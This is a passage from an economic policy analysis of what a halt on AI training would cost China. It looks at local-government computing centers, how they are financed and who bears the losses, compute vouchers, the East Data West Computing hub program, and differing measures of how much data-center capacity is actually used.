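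Rental prices give some evidence that scarcity props up the value of old equipment. Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* (2025) reports that H100 rents had fallen about 70 percent, from a peak of more than $8 an hour to around $2.50. Then new chips ran short. In 2026 SemiAnalysis found that one-year H100 contracts cost 40 percent more than at their low point in October 2025. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports that half the providers its researchers asked for clusters of just 64 H100s or H200s were sold out. But demand for inference was surging at the time. A halt would free training chips to compete for the same customers, so rents might not recover in the same way.

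Better software can extend a chip's life too. Analysts at Alpine Macro, an investment research firm, argued that the software released alongside new chips also speeds up older ones (Fortune, 2025). Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, has made a similar case, but the investor Michael Burry thinks large technology companies overestimate how long their chips will last.

In the invented example, two more years of life would raise the busy center's value under the halt from 180 to 270 million yuan. If rents also stayed at their old level, it would be worth 420 million, which would cover its unrecovered cost but is still 100 million less than without a halt. Some owners could gain from a halt, particularly if a chip stop pushed rents up. Cohen called such gains negative stranded costs and argued for subtracting them from estimates of the total.

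## Local-government computing centers and compute vouchers

City and county governments have often built computing centers before they knew who would rent them. The cost of a training halt to these centers depends on how officials planned them and whether tenants came. Who would bear a loss depends on how the governments raised the money.

### Why local governments build

Until the property slump of the early 2020s, Chinese local governments earned much of their revenue by selling land-use rights to developers, and construction kept local growth high. Many officials now want AI to take property's place. The Caixin commentary *For China’s Local Governments, AI Won’t Replace Real Estate* (2026) describes how local governments use subsidies and special bonds to build intelligent computing centers. It calls the hope a mirage because AI differs from real estate in the jobs it creates, the consumption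 it drives and its ability to pay for itself.

Officials also have personal reasons to build. Their superiors consider local growth and investment when deciding whom to promote, and a data center adds to recorded investment as soon as construction begins, whether or not customers arrive. City leaders usually change posts within a few years, leaving their successors to find tenants and repay the debt. Pan's *China sees glut of AI data centres* quotes an employee of a Chinese chip start-up who said in 2024 that provincial governments were rushing to support data centers with little thought for how the centers would operate afterward.

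National targets add to the pressure. In 2023, the industry ministry (MIIT) and other agencies issued the *Action Plan for the High-Quality Development of Computing Power Infrastructure*, which set a goal of more than 300 exaflops of computing by 2025, 35 percent of it for AI. Provinces divide goals of this kind among their cities. Hunan province's plan for 2022 to 2025 aimed to raise its AI computing from 200 petaflops to 1,500, and made the governments of Changsha and Xiangtan responsible for the increase along with several provincial departments. Districts then write their own plans. Yuzhong, a district of Chongqing, adopted a three-year compute plan in August 2025 to carry out the city's plans. Longgang, a district of Shenzhen, cited the city's action plan and the needs of prospective customers to justify a purchase of AI servers.

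Hunan also wanted its data centers to reach an average utilization of at least 60 percent. That target is much harder for officials to meet than the one for capacity, because buying equipment adds capacity but doesn't raise utilization unless companies want to use it.

Equipment makers encouraged local governments to build computing centers. In December 2020 the State Information Center, a research body under the national planning commission, published a guide to planning intelligent computing centers, which the server maker Inspur hosts on its website. The guide lists 11 uses, including image recognition, self-driving cars and unmanned shops. It came out two years before ChatGPT, so cities that followed it were not planning for the large language models that now account for much of the demand. By April 2024 Shan Zhiguang, a director at the State Information Center, warned that many localities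 were building to suit suppliers' sales plans instead of the market.

Some of those suppliers also benefited from national chip policy. Pan reports that many government-backed projects had tacit orders to favor Chinese processors. These often come from Huawei, whose Ascend chips power centers in Chongqing and elsewhere. The city of Beijing also planned in 2024 to subsidize companies that bought Chinese-made chips for computing services, according to the South China Morning Post's *Beijing to push subsidies for local firms to buy China-made chips*. Sinolytics' *China's AI compute centers* reports electricity subsidies of up to 50 percent in Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia for large facilities that use domestic chips.

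The preference for Chinese chips shrinks a center's market. A former manager at the AI company SenseTime told Pan that domestic chips work only with certain models, so a company that wants to train or run foreign models needs Nvidia chips and cannot use government-owned computing. Mixing several domestic brands also makes it harder to build large clusters. But a government that bought Ascend chips partly to support Huawei achieved that aim when it paid for them, and a halt would not undo it.

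### From approval to tenants

Xuchang, a city in the central province of Henan, financed a cloud computing center in 2024. The digital-industry company that applied for the project belongs to an investment group owned by the city's finance bureau. A district planning office approved the feasibility study in 2023. The company planned to build a four-story center from container modules between July 2024 and June 2025, with room for 600 racks of 8 kilowatts each and about 7,500 servers. At full load the racks would draw 4.8 megawatts.

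The budget was 610 million yuan. About 440 million of that was for cloud servers, storage, software and services, and 152 million was for the building, power and cooling. Machines with AI chips accounted for only 11.5 million, so a halt on AI training would have little direct effect on this center. Still, its funding shows one way a city can pay for computing. Special-purpose bonds supplied 385 million yuan, a Postal Savings Bank loan 120 million, and the company's own funds 105 million.

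The company expected to sell cloud services for medical imaging, public administration and state-owned firms. It had begun working with China Mobile, which could bring in customers or rent the halls itself, and it hoped to attract Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent. Although the city is far from the main technology hubs, the company forecast revenue of 2.98 billion yuan over 14 years. That averages 213 million a year, more than a third of the construction budget.

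The repayment schedule is more worrying than the forecast. Most of the bonds run for 15 years. The city repays 5 percent of the principal in each of years six to ten and 15 percent in each of the last five. If the servers last six years, about 90 percent of that principal will still be unpaid when they wear out, and the company will have to replace them to earn the money to repay it.

Some local centers have found tenants. CAICT's study of how AI centers serve their users includes several:

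- Lichuan, a county-level city in Hubei, runs iFlytek's Spark model and DeepSeek's models on Huawei hardware. Its center was more than 80 percent full within three months of opening, with customers in tourism, education, government and medicine.
- Wuhan's center opened in May 2021 and has 400 petaflops. More than 400 companies have joined it.
- Dalian's center has served 174 research teams and 55 companies.

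CAICT chose Lichuan as a model case, so it is probably better than average. The number of companies is also a poor measure of how much they use or pay. Revenue is clearer in the city of Wuxi, whose platform pools 3,555 petaflops from 20 centers and by 2025 had served 17 companies with deals worth 24 million yuan. The same capacity in H100s, fully rented for a year at $2.50 an hour each, would bring in about 550 million yuan. The centers also sell directly to customers, so the platform's deals are only part of their income.

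Most of this work is inference or fine-tuning of small models, so a cap of 10^25 or 10^26 operations per training run would not affect it.

### How many projects

Lists of Chinese AI centers mix finished sites with ones that are under construction or only announced. Pan cites the government-backed consultancy CCID, which counted more than 250 centers built or under construction in June 2024. Strider (2025), a report from an American intelligence company, gives the same number for mid-2024 but includes centers that had only been announced. Both figures come from government-affiliated researchers and may be the same count described differently.

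Strider also identified more than 750 exaflops of planned capacity, well above official targets. Part of the gap may come from comparing FP16 capacity with FP32 targets.

MIT Technology Review counted more than 500 projects announced in 2023 and 2024, and at least 150 finished by the end of 2024, according to TechRadar's *China has spent billions of dollars building far too many data centers*. Sixth Tone's *Can China's Unused Data Centers Get a Second Life?* dates more than 500 announcements to a shorter period, late 2023 to early 2024. Either way, builders had finished perhaps three in ten of the announced projects when the boom cooled, and investors may have spent little on many of the others.

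Some of the people involved had no background in computing. MIT Technology Review (2025) profiled Xiao Li, a real-estate contractor who became a data-center project manager in 2023. At the height of the rush, a single Nvidia H100 sold for up to 200,000 yuan on the black market. Jixi, a coal-mining city in the northeast, signed a 14-billion-yuan data-center deal with a construction company from Hainan, in the far south. The deal required the company to use only Chinese suppliers.

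Demand has since recovered, and construction has spread to smaller places. *Backlash vs boom* (Chen, 2026) reports that in July 2026 officials announced a 100-billion-yuan computing park on a barren island in Shatian, a coastal town in Guangdong, which they want to finish by 2030. Jiashan, a county next to Shanghai, opened the first phase of a 5-billion-yuan center with 15,000 petaflops and expects to double that capacity. The first phase alone has ten times the AI capacity that Hunan planned for its whole province in 2025, if both figures use the same precision.

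A halt would affect these two projects differently. Jiashan's owners designed their center partly to train new AI models, and its first phase could perform 10^25 operations in about 19 days at 40 percent of peak speed. A ceiling on training runs at that level would rule out some of the work they plan, though nearby Shanghai companies could use the center for inference. Shatian has announced far more investment than it can have spent so far, and could scale down its plans if a halt came early.

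Guizhou, a poor province in the southwest, has been building data centers for much longer. Its economy grew by an average of 7.4 percent a year over the past decade, partly through that investment, but its wage growth was the second lowest of any province, according to TechRadar's *China is quietly building a data center empire in its poorest provinces*. Andrew Stokols of Singapore Management University doubts that data centers do much for local employment. Residents of Guian New Area, which developed around Huawei's largest data center, are more positive and mention new roads, trade and jobs.

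Guizhou's government also has one of the heaviest debt burdens in China, ranking 30th in the country in 2024 on debt relative to revenue. TechRadar attributes the debt largely to infrastructure and incentive programs in general, so data centers may account for only a small part of it. Even so, the province would have less money than others to support a center that lost its customers.

### Who would bear a loss

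Local governments pay for computing in several ways, and each spreads a loss differently.

| Source of money | Who takes the first loss | Where the loss can go next |
|---|---|---|
| Special-purpose bond | City budget | Higher governments, through transfers |
| Financing vehicle's debt | The vehicle | Banks, which extend its loans |
| Bank loan to the project company | The company's other income and assets | The bank |
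| Leased chips | Whoever is still paying the lease when customers leave | The chips' owner, if the lessee defaults |
| State-firm equity | The shareholding company | Its government owner |

Provincial governments issue special-purpose bonds for public projects that have some income of their own. The city pays the interest and principal to the province, supposedly from that income. If Xuchang's center earns too little, the finance bureau can deduct the shortfall from the budgets of the bodies responsible. Bondholders are therefore unlikely to lose money, and they can learn almost nothing about the center from the interest rate. Xuchang pays between 2.2 and 2.5 percent a year on its three new bonds, although most of the money was for equipment that ages quickly.

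Local government financing vehicles are companies that borrow on a city's behalf, mostly off its budget. Li (2025), in *China LGFVs shift investment focus to digital infrastructure*, reports that they are moving into areas such as data centers because demand for roads and other traditional public works has slowed. Banks are their main lenders. 邹 (2023), a study from a think tank at Peking University's business school in Shenzhen, found no substantive defaults on these vehicles' bank loans, mainly because the banks were dealing with the bad risks themselves. After a halt on AI training, a bank that had lent to a vehicle with an empty center would probably extend the loan and recognize its loss slowly or not at all.

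A project company that borrows directly from a bank faces more risk. Xuchang's company must repay its 120 million yuan loan in full, if necessary from its other business or by selling assets. Principal repayments start in the loan's second year, four years before any are due on the new bonds. A sudden loss of customers would therefore first make it harder to repay the bank loan, the smaller of the company's two debts.

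Chip leasing moves part of the risk to private companies. Hongjing Technology, which listed in 2022 as a builder of smart-city systems, earned 91 percent of its revenue from computing services in the first half of 2025, according to its auditor's reply to the Shenzhen Stock Exchange. It rents out its own servers or sublets leased equipment. Its gross margin on computing fell from 19.6 percent in 2023 to 11.8 percent in the first half of 2025. If its costs stayed the same, a 12 percent fall in rents would wipe out that margin. When a customer leaves, a company that sublets still owes rent to the equipment's owner.

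Shareholders lose money before lenders do. In Xuchang, the city owns the company, so the 105 million yuan of the company's own funds is also public money. When a state-owned telecom carrier invests, any loss falls on a much larger company whose main owner is the central government.

In poorer regions, Beijing could also pay for some of the local losses. 邹 describes local governments that depend on central transfers to close their budget gaps, and doubts that large transfers to central and western China can continue indefinitely.

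There appears to be no published figure for the share of local debt that comes from data centers, and one would be hard to compile because a financing vehicle borrows for many projects at once and cities can redirect old bonds. Xuchang, for example, used 27 million yuan from bonds that Henan had issued in 2018 and 2020 for other purposes. A rough comparison suggests the national share is small. Sixth Tone reports that the planning commission put the cost of the whole East Data West Computing program, which steers data centers to eight hub regions, at up to 400 billion yuan. Even if local governments had borrowed all of it, that would be less than 1 percent of the roughly 47.5 trillion yuan they officially owed at the end of 2024. The share could be much higher for a single county with one large center.

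### How vouchers work

A compute voucher is a local subsidy that pays part of a company's bill for rented computing. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *From Vouchers to Visas* traces national support for vouchers to December 2023, when the planning commission included them in its guidance for the East Data West Computing program. Tom's Hardware's *China subsidizes AI computing for small domestic companies* dates their introduction to a policy of December 2024, but also describes a Chengdu program that began in 2023.

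Shanghai's 600 million yuan program is the largest that Tom's Hardware found. It covers up to 80 percent of what small and medium-sized companies spend on renting AI computing from local data centers. Chengdu pledged 100 million yuan in vouchers for research institutions, and Shandong 30 million.

Subsidies of this kind have often required companies to pay the full bill first, apply for a refund and wait. Beijing E-Town (2026), a development zone in the capital, launched a "model voucher" platform in July 2026 to remove those steps. Model vouchers subsidize using a finished model instead of renting chips. Any company legally operating in the zone can use the platform, which checks each company's credit automatically. Companies choose from commercial and open-source models on a service run by JD Cloud, and the platform deducts the subsidy at each call.

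The subsidy is up to 65 percent, on top of a discount for collective purchasing. If the discount cut a bill from 100,000 yuan to 90,000 and the full subsidy applied to the lower price, the company would pay 31,500. The zone also plans to speed up a compute voucher, so companies could get help with both.

Most vouchers are small compared with the cost of training a large model. At least 17 Chinese cities had promised compute vouchers in 2024, typically worth between $140,000 and $280,000, according to China Economic Review's *China offers AI ‘vouchers’ to start-ups*. At $2.50 an hour, $200,000 buys 80,000 hours on an H100. DeepSeek used about 35 times as many hours, 2.8 million, on the similar H800 to train V3. The Foreign Policy Research Institute concludes that vouchers can pay for small specialized models or inference but not for training foundation models. Even Zhejiang's offer of up to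 8 million yuan, about $1.1 million, would buy far less compute than V3's training used.

### Shortage or empty centers

Vouchers can look like evidence of a shortage. China Economic Review, summarizing Financial Times reporting, describes start-ups facing higher costs as American export controls made chips scarce. Technology companies with cloud businesses had canceled rental contracts to keep their GPUs for themselves. CAICT's September 2025 report on the compute economy also found that demand exceeded supply by a growing margin.

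Other details suggest that cities wanted to fill their own centers. Tom's Hardware links vouchers to the low load at some new data centers, and the subsidies steer customers to local facilities. Sixth Tone reports that a new center in Zhengzhou was giving free vouchers to local technology firms. It would have had little reason to do so if it already had a waiting list. The planning commission's guidance is also consistent with this motive, since it paired a program to build computing capacity with vouchers to help companies use it.

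Each explanation holds for a different part of the market. Where Nvidia clusters are scarce, a voucher helps a start-up compete for them with richer companies, but it adds no chips, so part of the subsidy goes to the clusters' owners through higher prices. Where a government center has unused Ascend chips, a voucher can attract a customer the center would not otherwise have had. A city's use of vouchers therefore doesn't show whether its computing is scarce. Figures on where companies spent their vouchers, and how many went unused, would be more informative.

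Voucher budgets are too small to keep many empty centers in business. If Shanghai spent all 600 million yuan in a year and paid 80 percent of each bill, it would support 750 million yuan of rentals. At $2.50 an hour, that is about 4,800 H100s in continuous use. CAICT puts Shanghai's AI computing capacity at 100 exaflops in July 2025, or roughly 100,000 H100s, so the program could fill less than 5 percent of it.

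Hohhot, the capital of Inner Mongolia, has a much smaller voucher program but more computing capacity. The city sets aside 50 million yuan a year for compute vouchers and 20 million for model vouchers, and has about 120 exaflops of AI computing, according to 廉 (2026). If the vouchers covered half of each bill, they would pay for about 670 H100s running all year, or 0.6 percent of the city's capacity. At half the rent, they would pay for just over 1 percent. Hohhot's centers depend on large customers who do not need vouchers.

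Another motive for cities is to attract AI companies, which Chinese localities often compete for. Qianhai, a district of Shenzhen, offers these companies a range of subsidies under the Shenzhen Qianhai Management Bureau's *Certain Measures of the Qianhai Shenzhen-Hong Kong Modern Service Industry Cooperation Zone*. E-Town's model vouchers fit this motive best, because they reward a company for being in the zone even though the models it calls could run in a data center anywhere.

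### Vouchers under a halt

Local governments could redirect vouchers from training to inference through existing programs. Companies can already use compute vouchers to run models as well as train them, and model vouchers pay only for the use of finished models. Some cities are planning for more inference anyway. Chongqing's June 2026 plan for a computing hub sets a target of 100,000 petaflops that the city can dispatch by 2027, partly from a "token factory" in Xinjiang that would produce cheap output from AI models.

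Beijing could afford to subsidize inference on all the chips that a halt would free from training, but many of the cities that own the centers could not. Corvino estimated in ChinaTalk that China used about 128,000 H100-equivalents for training, which would cost $2.8 billion a year to rent at $2.50 an hour each. If governments paid 65 percent of the cost of using them all for inference, the subsidy would be about $1.8 billion, or 12 billion yuan, a year. That is 20 times Shanghai's program but only an eighth of what officials have announced for Shatian alone. The Foreign Policy Research Institute already expects inland governments to come under pressure to cut voucher spending if the results disappoint.

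A large subsidy would not necessarily create much new demand. Some companies would use it to pay for inference they would have bought anyway, and the rest would need a reason to use more AI. The type of voucher would also affect which data-center owners benefit. A city can direct customers to its own equipment with compute vouchers that work only at local centers, provided the chips there can run the models those customers want. With a model voucher, the model's provider chooses the equipment and may prefer newer chips in a better location. If cities responded to a halt mainly with model vouchers, which E-Town has begun issuing for other reasons, much of the money could go to cloud companies and model developers while older local centers stayed empty.

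## The East Data West Computing program

Cities have mostly chosen their computing projects one at a time, but since 2021 Beijing has tried to influence where data centers go. Its East Data West Computing program (东数西算) is meant to let customers in the crowded east use the land and electricity of the interior. Location matters for a training halt because a cluster too remote to serve live users has fewer other uses when training stops.

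### Eight hubs and ten clusters

The program grew out of Guizhou's efforts to attract cloud companies, which began in the early 2010s. Stokols (2025), in *Energy and AI Coordination in the ‘Eastern Data Western Computing’ Plan*, describes how four national agencies took up the idea: the planning commission, the cyberspace commission, the industry ministry and the energy administration. Their implementation plan for national computing hubs, issued in May 2021, named the program's eight hub regions. Work began in February 2022 on the hubs and on ten data-center clusters inside them, according to Xinhua's *China empowers green, digital future with mega data project* (2022). Hanso (2025), in *More Than Meets the AI*, a study for an Estonian defense think tank, maps the clusters as follows:

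| Hub | Clusters | Work the agencies gave it in 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing-Tianjin-Hebei | Zhangjiakou | Real-time services, including AI inference |
| Yangtze River Delta | Yangtze River Delta, Wuhu | The same |
| Guangdong-Hong Kong-Macao | Shaoguan | The same |
| Chengdu-Chongqing | Tianfu, Chongqing | The same |
| Guizhou | Gui'an | First of all, work that can wait: back-office processing, offline analysis, storage and backup |
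| Inner Mongolia | Horinger | The same as Guizhou |
| Gansu | Qingyang | The same as Guizhou |
| Ningxia | Zhongwei | The same as Guizhou |

The agencies did not mention AI training. They were writing 18 months before ChatGPT and were planning mostly for ordinary cloud computing. They warned localities against rushing to build and limited the four single-province hubs to one cluster each.

Wang Jiandong, an official at the State Information Center, told China Securities Journal in June 2022 that one of the program's original aims was to fill empty racks in the west. He suggested that eastern and western cities share the resulting GDP and tax revenue. In August 2022, Gansu's government issued rules meant to stop its own cities from competing with the hub in Qingyang. Under the rules, new large data centers should in principle go to Qingyang, and city and county governments may not offer cheap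 land or tax breaks for new centers anywhere else in the province.

### The targets

Officials judge the hubs largely on how full they are, how much power they waste and how long data takes to reach them over the network (latency). The usual measure of fullness is the rack-up rate. Beijing Municipal Government guidance equates this with utilization, although a rack can be in use while its servers do very little. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is a center's total electricity use divided by the amount its computing equipment uses, so a PUE of 1.2 means cooling and other overheads add 20 percent.

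The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) set the first targets in July 2021, as China Securities Journal reported at the time. MIIT and five other agencies added more in the 2023 action plan for computing infrastructure. A December 2023 plan, covered in China Daily's *China accelerates building of national computing power network*, and a July 2024 plan for greener data centers set further targets.

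| Measure | Target set in 2021 | Later target, for the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Rack-up rate | 60% nationally by the end of 2023 | 60% nationally, with hubs well above the average |
| PUE of new large centers | Below 1.3 by the end of 2023 | 1.25 or less; 1.2 or less in hubs |
| Latency | Under 20 milliseconds one way within a hub | No more than 1.5 times the theoretical minimum on 80% of links between hub clusters |
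| Hubs' share of computing | Over 70% of the total by the end of 2023 | Over 60% of new capacity |
| Renewable power in new hub centers | None | Over 80% |

The deadline for using 60 percent of racks moved back two years, which suggests that China missed the original one. Hanso cites a Beijing industry association's finding, published in May 2025, that customers used only 34 to 41 percent of the racks in three of the western clusters, Gui'an, Qingyang and Zhongwei.

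The rules on new building became stricter as the problem persisted. In 2023 the agencies asked for stronger justification of projects in areas where less than half the racks were in use. By 2024 the rules barred such cities, in principle, from planning any more large data centers. Beijing did not control the number of centers well either. The 2023 action plan aimed for 50 intelligent computing centers by 2025, but by Hanso's count China already had 60 in 2023.

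### The money

Liu Liehong, head of the National Data Administration, said that direct investment in the hubs had passed 43.5 billion yuan by June 2024 and had brought total investment to more than 200 billion. Stokols treats the direct investment as government money and estimates that disclosed projects came to about 240 billion yuan by the end of 2024. Hanso is less definite about the source, describing funding from both public and private investors.

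In September 2025 the administration announced a much larger figure, saying that the program had driven more than one trillion yuan of "social investment", according to CCTV+'s *China's Eastern Data-Western Computing Project drives social investment, green growth*. Chinese officials use this term for any funding from outside the government budget, including investment by state-owned companies and state banks, according to a translator's note to the 2023 action plan. Both China Mobile's data center in Qingyang and Alibaba's in Zhangjiakou would therefore count.

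The total had risen about fivefold in 15 months. Some of that increase came from technology companies buying many more chips, but the administration probably also counted more kinds of spending. A trillion yuan is two and a half times the 400 billion that Sixth Tone reported as the upper limit for the whole program, but only about 2 percent of local governments' official debt.

The announcement did not separate AI chips from buildings, power equipment and ordinary servers, so one trillion yuan is far too high an estimate of what a training halt would put at stake.

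### Where the computing went

CCTV+ also reports that the hubs provide about 80 percent of China's intelligent computing. Three of the eight hubs surround Beijing, Shanghai and Guangzhou, so this figure does not show that computing has moved west. Zhao Xiaofang, an engineer at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, says 80 percent of China's computing was in the east before the program started. Much of that computing was probably in the eastern hubs.

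Irene and Nick make this objection at length in *“Eastern Data, Western Compute” is Fake*, a July 2026 article for ChinaTalk. They list the ten leading provinces and cities in CAICT's 2025 data, starting with Hebei, Guangdong and Jiangsu. Only Guizhou and Inner Mongolia are in the west. Eight of the ten are in hub regions, though, so the list is consistent with the official 80 percent. They think the program has mostly pushed data centers to the outskirts of rich eastern cities. Zhangjiakou's Huailai county, just across the border from Beijing, is a good example. According to Stokols, it led the country in computing in CAICT's 2024 index.

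Hanso's regional figures allow an estimate of the western share. At the end of 2024, Guizhou had 55 exaflops, Inner Mongolia's cluster 50.6, Qingyang 50 and Ningxia 31. If all four figures are in FP16, as Ningxia's is, they add up to about a quarter of the 748 exaflops that China reported a few months later. The estimate is shaky, partly because Hanso gives Shaoguan the same figure as Inner Mongolia, so one of the two may be a mistake.

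The largest new AI sites fit the slogan better. Everlyn and colleagues find that demand from big technology companies is moving the industry inland. The Star's *China is building an AI future far from its biggest cities* (2026) describes a cluster of construction sites in Ulanqab, an Inner Mongolian city of less than two million people. Epoch AI estimates from satellite images that one campus there has about 123,000 H100-equivalents and draws 221 megawatts, and expects it to reach 700 megawatts. The campus belongs to the landlord VNET and probably serves ByteDance. DeepSeek plans a one-gigawatt site in the same city, according to the news site Forkast. Huawei's campus at Horinger, also in Inner Mongolia, has about 81,000 H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*.

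Together the VNET and Huawei campuses hold roughly 8 percent of China's intelligent computing capacity, in a region with less than 2 percent of its people. They are far too big to serve only the inference needs of a sparsely populated region, which is the role Irene and Nick suggest for the western centers. However, Ulanqab is in the nearest part of the west, only about 300 kilometers from Beijing, so the companies' decision to build there does not prove that they would go to Gansu.

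### The electricity dispute

The planning commission justified the program partly by saying that electricity can account for 70 percent of a data center's operating costs. Irene and Nick reply that operating costs are a small part of total costs. They cite their colleague Aqib Zakaria's estimate that electricity makes up only about 5 percent of the total three-year cost of a 400-megawatt facility, because chips and construction cost much more.

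Both figures can be right. If electricity is 5 percent of the total and 70 percent of operating costs, then operating costs are about 7 percent of the total, and the rest is chips and construction. China Electronics News (2026) puts electricity at 60 percent of data-center spending, which could be true of a year's running costs but not of an AI center's whole cost.

The same newspaper reports that China Mobile's park in Qingyang pays 0.398 yuan per kilowatt-hour, 0.2 to 0.3 yuan less than in the east. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's Horinger campus has 170 megawatts of equipment and a capital cost of $6.4 billion. At full load with a PUE of 1.2, the campus would use about 1.8 billion kilowatt-hours a year, which would cost around $105 million at Qingyang's price. Over three years, electricity would make up close to 5 percent of the campus's total cost, and the discount would save between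 $160 million and $240 million, about 3 percent of the capital cost.

Other costs in the west could offset a saving of that size. Irene and Nick cite a 2021 industry report that found that 87.5 percent of China's data-center workers were in the north, east and south. Hanso reports that a private network line carrying one gigabit per second costs about 160,000 yuan a month, which is 75 percent of the total cost of some computing tasks.

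Once the owner has paid for the center, however, the 70 percent figure is more useful, because the owner then only needs to cover running costs to stay open. Cheap power would therefore help a western center stay open if a halt pushed rents down, especially if its chips were old and earned little.

Beijing also has reasons to build data centers in the west whether or not they are profitable. Ma (2026), in *Are Data Centers the Solution to China’s Renewables Excess Capacity?*, points out that the largest clusters are in Inner Mongolia and Ningxia, which also have high rates of curtailment (wind and solar farms cutting output that the grid cannot use). The energy plan that China published in June 2026 treats computing as an electricity load to connect directly to clean power. Ma infers that Beijing wants data centers to absorb surplus wind and solar power while its solar exports are causing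 resentment abroad.

Data centers are an imperfect match for surplus wind and solar power, because owners of expensive chips want to run them around the clock and solar farms stop at night. But that power can be used for inference as well as training. If using it is Beijing's main reason for building in the west, that reason would remain under a halt on training that still allowed inference.

The plan projects that computing will add more than 100 billion kilowatt-hours of demand every year until 2030, according to Dialogue Earth's *Computing power features in China's new-energy plan*. Each year's addition equals a constant load of about 11 gigawatts, or nearly half of the 24 gigawatts that Everlyn and colleagues count in China's whole fleet. The projection looks too high next to a forecast from the research firm BNEF, cited by The Star, that the capacity of computing equipment in active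 use will more than double in five years.

### Which work can travel

The data for a training run is sent once, at the start, and the run can then continue for weeks without anyone waiting for an answer. At four bytes a token, the text that DeepSeek used to pretrain V3 comes to about 60 terabytes, which a one-gigabit-per-second line could carry in under six days. Renting the line for a month would cost less than half a percent of the roughly $5.6 million that V3's chip-hours cost. Distance is a much bigger problem for a small customer who sends large files back and forth for a little processing.

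Inference for live users has a tighter latency limit, but distant data centers could still serve text chat. Light travels about 200 kilometers through optical fiber in a millisecond. Qingyang is roughly 1,400 kilometers from Shanghai, so a signal needs at least 7 milliseconds each way. Even at 1.5 times that minimum, which the 2023 action plan allows between hub clusters, the round trip would take about 21 milliseconds, well within CAICT's limit of 50 for text chat. The 2021 plan keeps computing for high-frequency trading and connected cars in city data centers, with a one-way limit of 10 milliseconds.

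Actual networks are slower than this. Hanso reports that data from Qingyang goes west to Lanzhou and then southeast to Xi'an before heading east, although China Securities Journal described a direct link to Xi'an in 2022. The detour adds about 700 kilometers. A March 2026 report in Communications Weekly, which Irene and Nick quote, found that many eastern companies are reluctant to move their work west because of the delay.

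Distance alone would therefore not prevent a remote training cluster from switching to chat or other text services. The switch's profitability would depend more on network routes, line prices and the type of chips than on distance. Some western centers have no AI chips to switch. Communications Weekly found that several hubs still had mainly general-purpose computing capacity.

### What Qingyang runs

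Qingyang, in eastern Gansu, had little computing capacity when it became a hub. In the first half of 2022 it started seven projects worth 1.98 billion yuan. In February 2023 it started ten more, worth 23.3 billion, according to a 2023 report on the news site Huanqiu. The city planned 300,000 standard 2.5-kilowatt racks by 2025 and 800,000 eventually, which it expected to bring in 100 billion yuan a year and create 30,000 jobs.

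The city met its target for AI computing. *Gansu to speed up data cluster projects* (Hu and Ma, 2026) reports that the city's capacity passed 100,000 petaflops by the end of 2025, and that the province expects more than 150,000 in 2026. The 2025 figure was about 6 percent of the national total. If chips with that capacity used as much power per petaflop as Huawei's Horinger campus, they would need a little over 200 megawatts, compared with 750 for the 300,000 racks the city had planned. A cluster can therefore reach its compute target while most of its planned space is empty or unbuilt.

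There is less information about what the chips are used for. An executive of a private data-center company told Stokols in 2024 that the firm had set up a subsidiary in Qingyang, and Stokols thought the subsidiary was probably training models on restricted Nvidia chips. The city government runs DeepSeek's models locally for public services, but this inference probably needs very few chips. Analysts quoted by Hanso say many western centers mainly store data, and they call the program "East Data, West Storage" (东数西存). A manager at a local data investment company in Zhongwei, the neighboring hub, said the center there still mostly rented out racks.

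There are signs of training, inference and storage in the western hubs, but no reliable figures for the share of each. The best evidence that a western hub depends on training comes from Ulanqab, where VNET has described its campus as built for large language models and as handling training-related requests. However, "training-related" could include fine-tuning and data preparation. The newest AI campuses in the west plausibly depend more on training than the eastern hubs do, but the older halls that rent out racks or store data probably do not.

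### From data centers to a computing network

The 15th Five-Year Plan, for 2026 to 2030, keeps East Data West Computing but makes it part of a national integrated computing power network, according to People's Daily's *How is China Building a National Integrated Computing Power Network?* (2026). Science and Technology Daily (2026) describes the network as linking data centers, supercomputing centers and intelligent computing centers with fast connections, so that customers can use them on demand. The aim has shifted from choosing sites for data centers to selling their computing capacity. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China, in DigiChina's *Forum*, attributes the change to American chip controls, which have pushed Beijing to get more out of the hardware it already has.

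Ideally, a customer in Shanghai would submit a job without caring where it ran, and a scheduling platform would send it to suitable chips with spare capacity. The platform would need data on which chips each center has and how busy they are, and China Daily (2026) reports that such monitoring is the first requirement. The government's action plan for connecting computing resources sets a goal of common standards and identifiers by 2026 and basic links between all public computing by 2028.

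Hardware is a harder problem than the network. Hanso describes jobs written for AI chips that arrive at centers with only ordinary processors, and software that runs at one center but not at another. Better network links would not fix either problem. They would help most where a western center has modern chips but lacks customers, and Beijing's plan to resell idle capacity depends on finding such centers.

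The network also raises the question of who gets the revenue when an eastern company's work runs in Gansu. In their 2024 plan, the agencies encouraged eastern and western regions to pair up, for example through "computing enclaves" (算力飞地), in which one region uses capacity in another. Zhongwei now rewards data-center builders only after they have found customers and installed the equipment.

Beijing pays for part of the network directly. Hanso reports that central budget funds and ultra-long-term treasury bonds finance the national data infrastructure, which the National Data Administration wants to have largely complete by 2029. The state grid companies pay for the power lines from a separate, much larger budget. Everlyn and colleagues put the companies' planned investment at more than 5 trillion yuan for 2026 to 2030, 40 percent more than in the previous five years. That money is for the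 whole electricity system, and the companies would have other uses for most of the new lines if the computing centers bought less power than planned.

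## Reports of underused capacity

Published figures for the share of China's AI computing capacity in use range from under 20 percent to more than 70 percent. Much of the disagreement arises because the sources counted different things. Any estimate of what a training halt would cost data-center owners depends on interpreting these figures correctly.

### Racked, allocated and used

Zheng Zheng, the Shanghai network manager who described the mismatch between training and inference clusters in November 2026, proposed judging computing by three rates, according to Yicai Global:

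- The rack-up rate is the share of racks that have servers installed.
- The allocation rate is the share of installed chips that the owner has assigned to customers.
- Effective utilization is the share of installed compute that is doing productive work.

Suppose a data center has room for 100 racks of servers. Its owner has filled 70, customers rent 50 of those, and they keep the chips busy 40 percent of the time. The rack-up rate is 70 percent, the allocation rate is 71 percent (50 of 70), and effective utilization is 29 percent (20 racks' worth of work out of 70). A journalist could accurately report any of these figures, or that 80 percent of the whole center's capacity is unused.

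The news site Guancha lists five measures in *中国算力过剩是个伪命题* (2026). One is the share of training time left after subtracting the time chips spend waiting for each other and recovering from faults. Another is whether the work brings in paying orders.

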